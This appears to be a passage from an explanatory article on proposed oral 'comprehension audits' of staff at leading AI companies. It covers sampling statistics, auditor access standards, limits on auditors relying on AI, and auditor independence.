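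The proposed remedy is an oral examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, study it and, at short notice, call in the people responsible for it. Those people must explain its design, how the code behaves and what process they followed, without using AI to produce their answers. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody fully can. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can explain it.

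Auditors can examine only a sample of the company's projects. If a quarter of the projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits can therefore detect widespread loss of understanding, but they could easily miss a single important project that is badly understood. The auditors would therefore also choose some projects by risk.

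Bodkin and colleagues hold that AI review is useful but can't replace human understanding unless someone proves it adequate. Unlike Danaher's objection, theirs is about safety and evidence, so a strong enough demonstration of safety would answer it. Understanding doesn't guarantee safety either, because a team can explain a flawed design perfectly. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company. A pilot could test whether teams that pass later have fewer serious defects than teams that fail.

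### Who audits the developers

Comprehension audits require outsiders to have access to a company's code and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to make this compulsory. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither promise includes testing what the staff understand. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported.

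Other standards differ in how much access they give auditors. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, sets conditions for independence and access to AI systems, but doesn't require access to the code or the people who wrote it. A separate proposal defines four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would spend months inside a company and could interview its staff. US bank regulators have long expected banks to document and test their models, but their 2026 guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because these technologies are so new.

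Any such rule also needs to specify how far auditors may rely on AI. If an evaluator asks one model to summarise code that another model wrote, someone outside the company has signed off on the code, but perhaps nobody outside understands it. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors use AI to find material and learn about it, but would require them to run the examination and justify the grade from their own knowledge. A review board would watch for auditors who rely too heavily on AI.

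This is a sensible limit for judging whether people understand their work. It would be too strict to apply to every audit, since no human team could read all the transcripts of a large safety test. For a test that size, auditors could let a model read the transcripts first if they reported which parts of the work it did and how many planted problems it missed.

Auditors also need enough independence to report unfavorable findings. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditor that gives one of them a failing result may lose a large part of its income, and under a voluntary scheme the company can also withdraw access. Requiring companies by law to accept auditors they didn't choose would protect that independence better than a promise of access.
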